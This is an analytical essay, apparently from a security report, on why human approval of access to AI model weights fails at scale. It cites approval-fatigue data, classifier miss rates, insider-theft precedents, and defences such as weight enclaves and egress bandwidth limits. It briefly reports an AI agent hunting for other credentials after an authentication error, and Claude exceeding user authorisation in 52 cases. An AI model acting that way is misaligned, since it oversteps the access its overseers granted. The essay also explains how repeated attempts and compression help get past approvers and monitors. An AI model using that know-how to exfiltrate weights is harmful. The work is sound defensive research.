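Bad requests for access to weights are presumably much rarer than one in a hundred. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied millions of searches for targets of very different frequencies. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players in the study spotted 92 percent of illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Two bad requests in 10,000 is 0.02 percent. (Players also had less practice at recognising the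 rarest items, which would be true of approvers and thefts as well.)

The evidence on adding a second person is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and other researchers tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that worked was mixing in bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly, but it also produced more false alarms. But *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites an experiment by Kunar and colleagues in which pairs of people reading simulated mammograms missed significantly less than people reading alone. A second approver may help with rare targets, but a developer would have to test this on its own approvers.

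Like the figures for code review, these miss rates can't serve as q, since a thief's request may contain nothing that looks wrong. But an approver may also have more time than Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers, who answered in under three seconds on average. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and a 2003 study that Fleck and Mitroff cite found that rarity had no significant effect on their accuracy. Approvers who spend ten minutes reading code are more like the radiologists, while those who click "yes" on a phone between meetings are more like the volunteers.

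When doctors prescribe drugs, software often warns them of an allergy or a dangerous combination, and they can override the warning. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug safety alerts. In a 2017 study, Ancker and colleagues found that the more reminders clinicians received during a patient's visit, the less likely they were to accept each one.

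An override isn't necessarily a mistake, because the doctor may have information that the software lacks. Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians treating outpatients overrode about half of their alerts, and the researchers judged about half of those overrides appropriate. The doctor is also more like the requester than the approver, because the doctor has already decided to prescribe the drug and wants to get past the alert.

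### Ninety-seven percent

People who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, also approve most of the requests they see. Claude Code can run commands on a user's computer, and in manual mode it asks for permission first. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post, reported that users accept 93 percent of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97 percent.

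An acceptance rate of 97 percent proves little on its own, since most commands are probably safe and an attentive user would accept those too. To find out how users respond to a bad command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and told them only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers refused it, a miss rate of 86 percent. If approvers missed bad requests at that rate and received two a year, the chance of at least one wrong approval would be 98 percent.

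The testers also refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Part of that drop could come from differences between testers, since those who click without reading reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

There are good reasons to expect an approver at an AI company to do better than the testers. The testers worked in a practice environment, had nothing of their own to lose, and weren't being relied on as an independent check. The result also supported Anthropic's case for replacing manual prompts with its own automated check. But the testers had one advantage over someone approving access to weights, because they could see the danger in the text of the command.

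People who get tired of prompts also find ways to avoid them. Anthropic reported that by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let certain shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. An approver with too many requests could similarly grant a month's access at a time, which would restore the standing access that the approvals were meant to end.

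### Cover and second attempts

Ten thousand requests a year is about 40 per working day. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, checking them all takes ten hours of staff time a day. If a company hasn't hired people for this work, even alert approvers will do shorter checks.

High volume also makes a bad request harder to catch after someone has approved it. Suppose an auditor can re-examine 500 requests a year. If there are only 500, the auditor sees all of them. If there are 10,000 and the auditor picks 500 at random, the chance of picking at least one of the two bad ones is about 10 percent (1 − 0.95²).

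A thief can raise b by trying repeatedly. At a miss rate of 24 percent, five attempts have a 75 percent chance of producing at least one approval (1 − 0.76⁵), if each attempt is independent. The same approver would probably refuse the same request again, so that figure is too high for a thief who simply resubmits it. But the thief can choose another approver, and can use a refusal such as "please say which model and why the logs aren't enough" to work out what to write next time.

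If there were only three requests a month, everyone would notice when someone reworded a refused request and sent it to a different colleague. At 40 requests a day, honest engineers do this routinely, so it doesn't stand out.

One response is to limit the number of attempts. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) reviews commands in place of the user. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in one session, the user has to take over. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude exceeded what the user had authorised. If every attempt had an independent 17 percent chance of success, an attacker stopped after three attempts would still succeed 43 percent of the time, and one allowed 20 would succeed about 98 percent of the time. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the 52 cases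 weren't attempts at theft, but the risk grows quickly with the number of attempts allowed. Even a low limit probably isn't enough unless someone finds out why the requester was repeatedly refused.

### Requests from AI agents

At software companies, AI has already produced work faster than people could approve it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that somebody has accepted.

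By April 2026 the company's developers were producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment by the end. AI reviewers made up much of the shortfall and by then covered 84 percent of pull requests.

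Code quality didn't obviously suffer, since developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before. Reviewers may have been skipping the changes that least needed a person, or the AI reviewers may have caught the errors. He and his colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects, as well as problems that appear later. It is even less useful for detecting theft, because a malicious change that works as intended gives nobody a reason to undo it.

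This was one company with unlimited AI budgets and enthusiastic managers. The researchers treat its gains as an upper bound for the industry, but AI developers probably resemble it more than the average firm does. The Decoder reported that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic too.

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, can make far more requests than engineers can. About 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic screened every action before it happened, more than a billion that month, and blocked about one in 47,000. At ten seconds per action, human review would have required more than 17,000 full-time staff.

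Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that a separate system examines agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious. These figures cover all the agents' research and engineering on the platform, most of which presumably never involved plaintext weights.

Agents can also make bad requests without a thief. Anthropic describes an agent that ran into an authentication error and started searching files and settings for other credentials instead of asking for permission. If agents do this even occasionally, the number of bad requests, b, grows with the amount of work they do. If they make a million requests that could release a copy of the weights, and one in 10,000 is bad, there are 100 bad requests. Even a miss rate of 1 percent then gives a 63 percent chance of at least one wrong approval.

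### Frequency and recovery

How often an approval occurs is a separate question from how much the victim can recover after a wrong one, and the usual precedents differ on both.

| | Mostly recoverable | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Rare** | An exceptionally large loan payment, such as Citibank's to Revlon's lenders | A nuclear launch |
| **Frequent** | Ordinary bank payments | Plaintext access to weights, if a copy can leave; cryptocurrency transfers |

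Neither a bank's quick second check nor a slow nuclear launch procedure suits approvals in the bottom right cell. Bybit's approvals were in that cell too, and having several approvers didn't prevent the theft.

The table puts payments in too favorable a position, as the Bangladesh Bank theft showed. Plaintext access would move left in the table if other controls kept the copy inside the developer's systems, and up if fewer jobs required it.

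### Learning from thousands of requests

A large volume of approvals may make misuse easier to detect, as it does in payment fraud. A card company that has seen thousands of a customer's purchases can question one that doesn't fit, such as expensive jewellery bought in a country the customer has never visited. With only three purchases on record, it couldn't tell what was unusual. A developer with a long log of requests might similarly notice that an account which normally asks for crash reports has just asked for a whole model, or that one approver has never refused a particular colleague.

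Anthropic's experiment offers some support for automated screening. Its classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and did as well late in a session as early on. It blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it had allowed. Requiring the tester's approval as well as the classifier's would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

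The classifier also judges commands without seeing Claude's explanations for them, so Claude can't talk it into a bad decision. Société Générale's control staff did hear Kerviel's explanations. But in most of the misses Anthropic examined from the earlier tests, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous and wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A thief with a convincing reason and a colleague's approval could exploit the same weakness.

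False alarms matter more as requests increase. In those tests, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions by mistake. At that rate, a developer with 10,000 requests a year would get about 40 false alarms, and one person could investigate all of them thoroughly. A billion actions a month would produce four million false alarms. Screening is therefore more useful for a few thousand human requests than for agents' actions, even though agents are the reason it is needed.

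Card companies can also learn which purchases their software should have stopped, because customers complain about payments they didn't make. Developers have no comparable supply of confirmed weight thefts, so they must rely on invented attacks and on lesser misbehaviour such as Anthropic's 52 cases. Researchers also make many honest requests that nobody has made before, and a patient insider can avoid standing out by asking for what colleagues ask for at the usual time of day.

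Screening also has to finish before access begins, because finding a theft afterwards won't bring the copy back. An unusual request should wait until someone has looked into it, which is practical with 40 such requests a year but not with 40 a day.

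## Closer precedents: weapon design files, cipher keys and confidential research data

AI developers can't get a stolen copy of model weights back, so they have more to learn from people who guard information than from people who guard warheads or payments. A thief can copy a weapon design, a cipher key, an intelligence file or a patient's record and leave the original in place. Organisations that hold such information have also used two-person rules, with mixed results. They seem to have done better when they removed people's means of carrying a copy out, which an American weapons laboratory learned slowly and at great expense.

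### Wen Ho Lee's tapes

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico designs nuclear weapons for the US Department of Energy. In 1993 and 1994 Wen Ho Lee, a scientist in its weapons design section, X Division, copied secret design files onto nine portable computer tapes. He made a tenth in 1997. *Statement by FBI Director Louis J. Freeh* gives the total as 806 megabytes.

The most detailed account of Lee's method comes from the prosecution, in Reno and Freeh's (2000) *Statement for the Record* to Congress. According to the statement, the laboratory's computer system had a secure partition for classified work and an open one that people could reach from the internet. Scientists often moved unclassified files into the secure partition to use its faster computers. To move the results back, they saved each file with a command that marked it as unclassified, then sent it through a computer called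 Machine C. Lee marked 19 large bundles of classified files as unclassified.

In effect, the requester approved his own request. A second person would probably have stopped him, because the label didn't match the contents. When a physicist from X Division later read a list of the files, the descriptions alone suggested they were highly classified. An approver who reads "debugging inference" on a request for access to model weights has no such mismatch to notice.

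Lee still needed a tape drive, which scientists in X Division didn't have. He used the computer of a colleague in another division, who showed him how to make tapes. That computer couldn't reach the secure partition, but the files were already in the open one. By 1997 the laboratory was letting users attach tape drives directly to secure computers, which presumably made work easier for many honest scientists. It also let Lee make the last tape without using false labels, going through the open partition or relying on his colleague.

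The system logged what each user did, and investigators later used the logs to reconstruct Lee's steps. But the downloading had taken nearly 40 hours spread over 70 days, and some of the files had been in the open partition for more than five years before anyone acted.

Officials removed Lee's access to X Division in December 1998. In January he asked the computer help desk to restore his account, and staff who didn't know why it was blocked restored it. He used it to delete files. When he later complained that deleted files weren't going away, the help desk told him how to erase the backup copies too. A developer that revokes an engineer's access to weights could make the same mistake if the people who restore accounts see their job as helping colleagues.

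### One count and the missing tapes

A grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one, downloading weapons secrets to a computer that wasn't secure, and the government dropped the rest. Judge James Parker sentenced him to 278 days, slightly less than he had already spent in jail, and apologised for the "unfair manner" of his detention. According to ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea*, the judge said the officials responsible had embarrassed the entire nation.

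The Irish Times' *Los Alamos scientist freed* reported that Lee swore he had never meant to harm the United States and had never passed the secrets to anyone. Reno and Freeh conceded that the FBI had no direct evidence that he had given classified information to a foreign government. They also admitted that the lead FBI agent had to correct his testimony, but denied that investigators had singled Lee out because of his Asian descent. The case is therefore good evidence of how someone can copy guarded files, but not of spying.

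Experts disagreed about how important the files were. A Los Alamos scientist testified that in the wrong hands they could "change the global strategic balance", while the defence argued that much of the material was already public. Reno and Freeh objected that the defence's experts hadn't examined the tapes.

Investigators recovered three of the ten tapes. Shortly before the plea, Lee revealed that he had made copies, so 14 or more tapes could be missing instead of seven. The FBI had interviewed over 1,000 witnesses and examined more than a million computer files without discovering the copies. Lee said he had thrown the tapes away, and the FBI later searched a landfill but didn't find them.

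Reno and Freeh said the government accepted the plea mainly to find out what had happened to the tapes. It dropped 58 charges in return for Lee's sworn testimony and a lie detector test. A developer whose weights were stolen might make a similar deal with the thief, but it would get information about the copies, with no guarantee of recovering them.

A model that takes up two terabytes is about 2,500 times the size of everything on Lee's tapes. At his pace, copying it would take roughly 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years. A modern portable drive can record two terabytes in a few hours, so the size of the weights protects them only if the developer limits the transfer speed of every route out of its systems.

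In another respect, weights are easier to guard than weapon designs, because weapon designers carry much of what they know in their heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction within AI. The techniques behind a model are spread across code, documents and people, and an employee can leak them in conversation, whereas a developer can keep the weights on a few secured servers. Controls on computers should therefore protect weights better than they protected weapon designs, although someone with the weights can work out some of the techniques.

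### Scientists and the people who guard their work

In March 1999, while investigators were still working out what Lee had copied, President Clinton asked a panel of his intelligence advisers to examine security at the weapons laboratories. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999) praised the Department of Energy's science but called its record on secrecy the worst the panel's members had ever seen.

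The panel blamed part of this on the laboratories' culture. Nuclear physicists resented rules made by administrators who didn't fully understand their work. The administrators couldn't easily tell which rules unreasonably burdened research. They also knew the jargon only generally, so they struggled to judge what a scientist might give away at an international meeting.

AI developers face a similar choice when they pick approvers, because a security officer may not understand the request and a fellow engineer is working to the same deadline as the person making it. Los Alamos had both kinds of people but didn't find a good way to combine them.

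Access also grew because it was convenient. Auditors found that one weapons laboratory had given clearances for nuclear weapons data to more than 2,000 employees who didn't need them. Elsewhere, people had received clearances for secure areas just to shorten the walk from their cars to their offices. Each clearance probably looked harmless by itself.

In 1986 the department's inspectors warned that an authorised user at one laboratory could deliberately declassify a file without detection and move it to the open partition. Lee later used this weakness. In a more recent case, laboratory officials at first refused to fix a security flaw because nobody had assigned a probability to the loss. An AI developer could make the same excuse about almost any theft of weights, since it has so few past cases from which to estimate a probability.

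The department had nine secretaries in 22 years, and the panel accused officials of defeating reforms by waiting for the reformers to leave. A year later the panel's chairman said the department had done little, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000). By then two hard drives containing nuclear secrets had disappeared from Los Alamos and turned up. The campaign group POGO says they reappeared behind a copying machine, with no fingerprints on them.

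The panel had only 90 days and acknowledged that most of the evidence about past spying supported plausible inferences but not proof. It also argued that good science is compatible with strong security, citing NASA and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA as places that had both. That comparison is a little generous, because most of NASA's work is much less dangerous than a warhead design.

### Two disks that never existed

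On 7 July 2004, staff taking an inventory at Los Alamos couldn't find two classified disks. They began searching more than 2,000 safes and vaults, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs Complex-Wide Stand-Down of Classified Operations* (2004). Within days the laboratory's director had stopped all but critical work, citing the disks and a laser accident that had partly blinded a student. From 26 July the department also halted work with removable classified media at its other sites.

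By mid-August, there were reports that the disks had never existed, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004). The department confirmed this in January 2005. Somebody had recorded bar codes for two disks that were never made, and the FBI reached the same conclusion, according to the Associated Press' *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005). The department still cut the fee of the University of California, which managed the laboratory, by $5.1 million. It described the "cultural weaknesses" revealed by the investigation as severe, according to the Los Angeles Times (2005).

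Most low-risk work had resumed within a month, but the shutdown didn't officially end until May 2005. The laboratory estimated the cost at $121 million, and the agency overseeing it estimated up to $370 million. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors, found neither figure accurate because the laboratory hadn't recorded how much time its staff spent on the shutdown. Some of that time was useful, since reviewers identified more than 3,400 safety and security concerns. But Physics Today's *LANL Resumes Work, Morale Stays Low* described lasting resentment among the scientists.

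An inventory of disks tracks the disks rather than the information on them, so it can report a loss when nothing has gone missing, and it can't detect a copy made onto an unlisted tape. False alarms also increase with the number of items. Los Alamos had just cut its recordable media by 50,000 units, or 60 percent, according to Nextgov's *Taming the wild west* (2004), which implies an earlier total of about 83,000. If one record in 10,000 were wrong, a full count of 83,000 items would produce about eight false alarms. A developer that tracked every authorised copy of its weights would have far fewer items to count, and so fewer false alarms.

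The shutdown also gives some idea of the harm a serious delay does. Managers said that almost all of the laboratory's important programmes had recovered by the autumn of 2005, although some had less time left to analyse tests. An AI company that stopped for ten months would find it harder to recover, because its competitors would keep working.

### Computers without removable media

In 2000, security experts had proposed a better remedy, which was to have staff do classified work on computers with no removable media, leaving no disks to lose and no easy way to make one. According to an account from POGO's documents, quoted in Network Computing's *Watchdog*, the plan would cost $10 million to $15 million and raise confidence that the laboratories could stop a trusted insider from low to "near certainty". POGO says that an official feared the change would hurt morale, and that the plan was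 not carried out.

Near certainty was probably too optimistic, and a group campaigning for the change made the figures public. But even $15 million is only about an eighth of the laboratory's own cost estimate for the shutdown four years later.

In May 2004, two months before the shutdown, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham had called for diskless computers at all the department's laboratories within five years. Los Alamos meanwhile reduced the amount of removable media it had to guard. By March 2005 it had destroyed about 15,000 pieces and moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 vaults run by a small number of specialists. By 2008 it had just over 4,300 pieces, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008).

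This came too late to stop a contractor's employee from copying classified information onto a USB thumb drive and taking it home, where police found it in October 2006. Nobody counting the laboratory's registered disks would have noticed the thumb drive. POGO complained that, six years after Lee's plea, staff could still walk out with a memory stick.

After 2006, Los Alamos National Laboratory moved classified computers and their storage into locked areas and left staff with a screen, keyboard and mouse. Its cyber security manager explained on the laboratory's website that people in classified offices would no longer be able to write to portable media. *Medialess Computing*, a set of slides from the laboratory, describes one part of it with 1,566 classified users, where only the machines that controlled equipment still had disks.

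Scientists could keep using the design files without approval, because using the files no longer let them make copies. The remaining approvals covered a few vaults and the people who ran them.

A scientist could still photograph the screen, which might be enough to steal an important drawing. But stealing a model with a trillion weights would take 100 million photographs if each captured 10,000 weights. Removing portable media therefore suits weights even better than weapon designs. However, machines that run a model also have fast network connections, so a developer that blocks only the USB ports leaves open a route that can carry more data.

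### Cipher keys, which can be changed

The US government also protects its cipher keys with a vault and a few custodians. A key is a secret value that controls how a machine scrambles a message, and anyone with the same machine and a copy of the key can read it. Stealing a key means copying it, as with model weights.

The government requires two-person integrity for top-secret keys, a rule much like the nuclear one. The safe has two combination locks, and no one may know both combinations.

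John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, began selling cipher keys to the Soviet Union in 1967, and his spy ring lasted until 1985. He could photograph key lists he was authorised to handle and put them back, so a count would have found none missing. A second person in the room would have made photographing them much harder.

If the government learns that someone has stolen a cipher key, it can tell every user to change to a new one. Many keys last only a day, so a thief has to keep stealing them. But an enemy who has recorded old messages can still read them with the stolen key, so even here, changing keys recovers only part of the loss.

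A stolen cipher key loses its value because other people stop using it. A developer can retire a stolen model and train a new one, which may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but the stolen copy will still run as well as before because it doesn't need anyone else's cooperation.

Two-person integrity is a better fit for the key to an encrypted copy of the weights. The key is short, few people need to handle it, and they could do so rarely enough that two custodians wouldn't have to rush. The developer would have to guard the key for as long as the model is worth stealing, because even if it re-encrypts its own copies with a new key, the old key will still decrypt a copy that a thief already has.

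Two custodians can also become targets, as the guards at Brink's-Mat did. Pedersen recounts that in 2004 robbers in Northern Ireland took relatives of two Northern Bank officials hostage. Both officials had keys to the bank's vault, and they helped the robbers steal £26.5 million. Having very few custodians makes them easier to vet, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to find out whom to threaten.

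### The National Security Agency after Snowden

The National Security Agency (NSA), which oversees the protection of the government's keys, guarded its own files less well. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked for the agency as a system administrator, gave journalists a large collection of its secret documents. To keep computers running, administrators often need the power to read or copy whatever is on them.

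That June the agency's director, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule for administrators. In August he said the agency also planned to cut their number by about 90 percent and automate much of their work. Reuters reported that the agency had about 1,000 administrators. The cuts would remove dangerous access, whereas the two-person rule puts a colleague beside the person who has it.

An incident NBC News reported in 2014 suggests how the first might fail. According to an NSA memo, a civilian employee typed his password into Snowden's computer at Snowden's request, and Snowden captured it. Snowden has denied stealing passwords. If the memo is right, the employee gave a second person's authority to an action he didn't understand, and probably thought he was being helpful.

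In 2016, the Department of Defense's inspector general examined seven of the agency's roughly 40 security measures. The agency had introduced two-person access to its data centres and machine rooms, but staff didn't consistently secure the server racks inside. It had also strengthened the login process for administrators but hadn't extended the change to all other high-risk users.

Three of the seven measures had gone worse. The agency hadn't fully installed technology to monitor its privileged users, and it hadn't effectively reduced the number of those users or of people authorised to transfer data. Officials could no longer produce the spreadsheet they had used to make their original count of privileged users. The inspectors concluded that the measures hadn't fully achieved their aim of reducing the risk from insiders. The public version of the audit omits many figures, so outsiders can't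 tell how close the agency came to its 90 percent target.

In August 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, who had been taking secret material home for about two decades. Prosecutors said investigators had seized about 50 terabytes of data. That is enough to hold 25 copies of a two-terabyte model. Not all of the data was classified, and he must have taken much of it before 2013, so his case doesn't show that the new measures failed.

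The NSA had trouble despite having strong reasons to act, legal powers that no company has and three years to do the work. An AI developer that promises a two-person rule for its administrators should expect similar trouble. It could start by counting everyone who can read the memory of a machine that holds the weights, including staff at cloud companies, and publish whether the number is falling.

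Automation helps only if someone checks the people who write the automated tools, because a copying command hidden in a tool would run on every machine. In 2009, the computer scientists Potter, Bellovin and Nieh designed a way to check administrators. Two administrators separately make the same change on copies of a system, and the software applies it to the real system only if the results match, so neither has to trust the other's explanation. This doubles the work and requires a task with a predictable result, so it would suit a routine server upgrade better than the search for the fault behind the garbled text.

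### Research on data that nobody may take away

Health services and statistical offices have a problem that looks more like an AI company's. Thousands of outside researchers want to study confidential records about patients, workers or firms, and what they plan to do next often depends on what they have just found. In Britain, services such as the Office for National Statistics' Secure Research Service let them do it without giving them the records. A typical project goes like this:

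1. The researcher completes training, and the service approves the project.
2. The researcher analyses the records through a remote connection, in an environment with no internet access and no means of downloading files.
3. When a table or chart is ready to publish, the researcher asks the service to release it.
4. A trained checker looks for anything that could identify a person or a company. Some services use two checkers.
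5. If the checker is satisfied, the service releases that file and nothing else.

A researcher using confidential data can run many analyses without asking anyone, because only the results that leave the secure environment need approval. Weight enclaves work the same way.

OpenSAFELY, a service for studying English patients' records, keeps researchers even further from the data. They write their programs using dummy records, and the system runs the programs on the real ones. An engineer could likewise develop a diagnostic tool on a worthless model and never see the real weights. But the garbled text might appear only with the real model, in which case each failed attempt would mean another wait.

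The checkers work for the service, so they don't share the researchers' deadlines. They also have rules to apply, and a common one is to refuse any table with a count below ten, since people in such a small group might be recognisable.

Even a careful checker can miss what two tables reveal together when each is harmless alone. Suppose one table shows that 30 patients at a clinic have a certain disease, and another shows that 29 of them are adults. Both counts are well above ten, but subtracting one from the other reveals that exactly one patient with the disease is a child. A different researcher may have published the first table months earlier. Rounding counts to the nearest five, as OpenSAFELY does, would make both tables show 30. There is little public evidence on how often checkers make such mistakes, partly because nobody may notice that a published table identifies someone.

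National services support hundreds of projects and typically aim to answer requests within a few working days. A checker can review a simple table in minutes, but an unfamiliar statistical model may take much longer. In 2020 Alves and Ritchie proposed sorting requests as a factory sorts its jobs, so that routine ones go through quickly and checkers can focus on unusual ones. A British project called SACRO has since built software that tests tables as researchers produce them and flags possible problems, though a person still makes the final decision.

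These checks work because the outputs are small enough for a person to read. A checker can understand what each number in a 50-number table means, but nobody can do that with a trillion weights. The research services have already run into this problem, because some researchers want to take out machine-learning models trained on patients' records, and a model can memorise part of what it was trained on. British researchers in the 2022 GRAIMATTER project recommended testing such models with simulated attacks before releasing them, since reading them wouldn't be enough.

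A developer guarding weights has an easier task, because it only needs to check whether the numbers are leaving, not what they mean. The engineer investigating garbled text needs to take away an error message or a chart, which a checker can read. A thief could try to hide pieces of the model in such files, but if each file held one megabyte of stolen weights, a two-terabyte model would require two million files. At 10,000 approved requests a year, that would take 200 years, or 50 if the thief first compressed the model to a quarter of its size. Output checking doesn't help with an approved transfer to a cloud company, because all two terabytes are supposed to leave.

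## Limiting what any approval can release

Few people who request access to weights need to take a copy away. If the systems around the weights let an engineer find a fault but not take a copy, the developer can survive a colleague wrongly approving a thief's request.

In a March 2026 draft, Thiergart and colleagues describe how to build such systems. They cover only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that companies can reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker as capable as 1,000 experts working for years with state backing and up to $1 billion. Such an attacker may get past any number of approvals, so some of the limits are meant to hold after all other defenses have failed.

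### Inside a weight enclave

The weight enclaves sit inside the company's wider network, which has no outside connections. Each enclave occupies a single building and has no direct network link to any other enclave. The company decides which models are dangerous enough to need this protection, and weaker models can stay on the wider network.

An enclave runs only signed programs on an approved list. Each signature is computed from the program's exact contents with a secret key, so it no longer matches if anyone changes a single character. The AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do the model's calculations, also check signatures, down to those on the small routines that carry out each step.

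The ban on interactive coding follows from this. On an ordinary cluster, an engineer types a command, looks at the result and types another. Each command is in effect a new program that nobody else has examined, and one of them could copy the weights.

Questions for the model can enter the enclave and answers can leave it, but hardware limits how fast data flows out. Anything too big to send at that speed has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a drive that someone carries to another site.

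To keep data from bypassing the limit, the draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the areas that house the network. It also puts the enclaves' computers in shielded racks that cut radio emissions to about a ten-billionth of their power. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that spies can read, and Thiergart and colleagues worry that an advanced model could vary those signals on purpose to communicate.

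A network with no outside connections can't serve the public. The draft's main use case is a company that earns more from using its best model for internal AI research than from selling access to customers. A developer that sells access to the same model has to let far more data out, which loosens every limit in this design.

### How long a copy takes to leave

An outbound bandwidth limit sets a minimum time for stealing a model over the network:

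time = size / rate

At one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte model takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to leave a data centre, however the thief got in. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) observe in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that.

Suppose a colleague wrongly approves two hours of access for a thief, on machines whose only outbound link is limited to one megabyte per second. The thief can take at most 7.2 gigabytes, or 0.7 percent of the model. The thief would need 139 such approvals to take all of it, instead of the one that would be enough without the limit. The real number would be higher, because everyone else's traffic uses the same link.

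Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft. They also want companies to monitor traffic and search for hidden data, but the limit doesn't depend on either. They give no figure for the rate and list the right threshold among their open questions. A company would have to choose a rate based on the size of its model and how long it thinks a theft should take.

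In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which it described as more specific to protecting weights than its other security measures. By Anthropic's account, the controls work partly by detecting unusual bandwidth use, a sign of possible theft, so that security systems can block the traffic. The company expected eventually to set outbound data rates so low that a thief would struggle to finish before being noticed, even after compromising much of its systems. It published no rate, so outsiders couldn't work out how long a theft would take.

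Anthropic also reported that introducing the limits had forced it to find out how data was leaving its internal systems. Any developer would have to do the same, since it can't limit data flows it doesn't know about.

### Compressed copies

The size in the formula is the size of what the thief sends, which can be much smaller than the original file. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but those compressed models have to work quickly and well without further training. A thief can compress a model further, accepting a badly damaged copy and repairing it later with more training.

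Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, claim that thieves could shrink models 16 to 100 times with little loss. These are the times for a one-terabyte model at three rates:

| Outbound limit | Uncompressed | Shrunk 16-fold | Shrunk 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours | 10 minutes | 100 seconds |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 17 hours | 2.8 hours |
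| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years | 72 days | 11.6 days |

Compression also reduces the number of wrong approvals a thief needs. At one megabyte a second, stealing a model would take nine two-hour sessions if it were compressed 16-fold, and two if it were compressed 100-fold.

The evidence for the smaller factor comes from a model with 1.5 billion weights, tiny by current standards. After compression and repair, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. The researchers call this 16-fold compression, but they reduced each weight from 16 bits to 1.15, which is closer to 14-fold. A model with 7 billion weights fell much further, from 70.5 to 48.5 percent, at about tenfold compression. Guessing would score about 25 percent. The larger model got only a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain some of the difference.

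Brown and colleagues also suggest that a model with 70 billion weights might survive 160-fold compression. They inferred this from how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, without fully testing what the model could still do. Their measurements suggest that larger models compress better, which would be bad for developers of the largest ones. A cautious developer should probably plan for 16-fold compression and treat 100-fold as possible but unproven.

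Brown and colleagues consider several defences, and they differ a great deal in what they achieve:

- A limit on uploads, set no higher than legitimate users need, directly lengthens the theft. The researchers call it one of the most straightforward and effective defences.
- Limits on transfers inside the data centre help when a service also produces pictures, speech or video, which need much more bandwidth than text. The servers holding the language model can have a narrow link to the servers that produce the rest.
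- Further training can make a model harder to compress, but in their test this raised the cost of compression by only 3 to 10 percent.
- Rearranging the weights at regular intervals, without changing what the model does, is meant to stop a thief from fitting together pieces stolen on different days. The researchers found that a thief could undo much of the rearrangement.
- A hidden watermark can record when and where a copy came from. Theirs took a tenth of a second to add and survived some further training, though they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it.

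They favour the watermark because it is cheap and effective at tracing a theft, though it can't bring the copy back.

In their estimates for a model the size they assume for GPT-4, the time needed to steal it depends heavily on the type of output. They imagine a thief who controls 200,000 customer accounts and can hide stolen data in a tenth of the output those accounts receive. Stealing the uncompressed model would take about 16 years if the accounts received only text, and about four months if each also received one picture a day. Compressing the model 32-fold would cut those times to about six months and under four days. They also assume a 0.1 percent chance of detection each day, so the text-only thief would have a 0.2 percent chance of finishing undetected without compression and an 83 percent chance with it.

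### Answers have to get out too

A developer could respond to compression by lowering the limit on outgoing data. For the theft of a one-terabyte model to take a year even after 16-fold compression, the limit could be no higher than about two kilobytes a second, or roughly 330 words of plain text a second. That might be enough for a few hundred researchers reading answers. But if Anthropic's 30,000 AI agents shared it, each would get one word every minute and a half.

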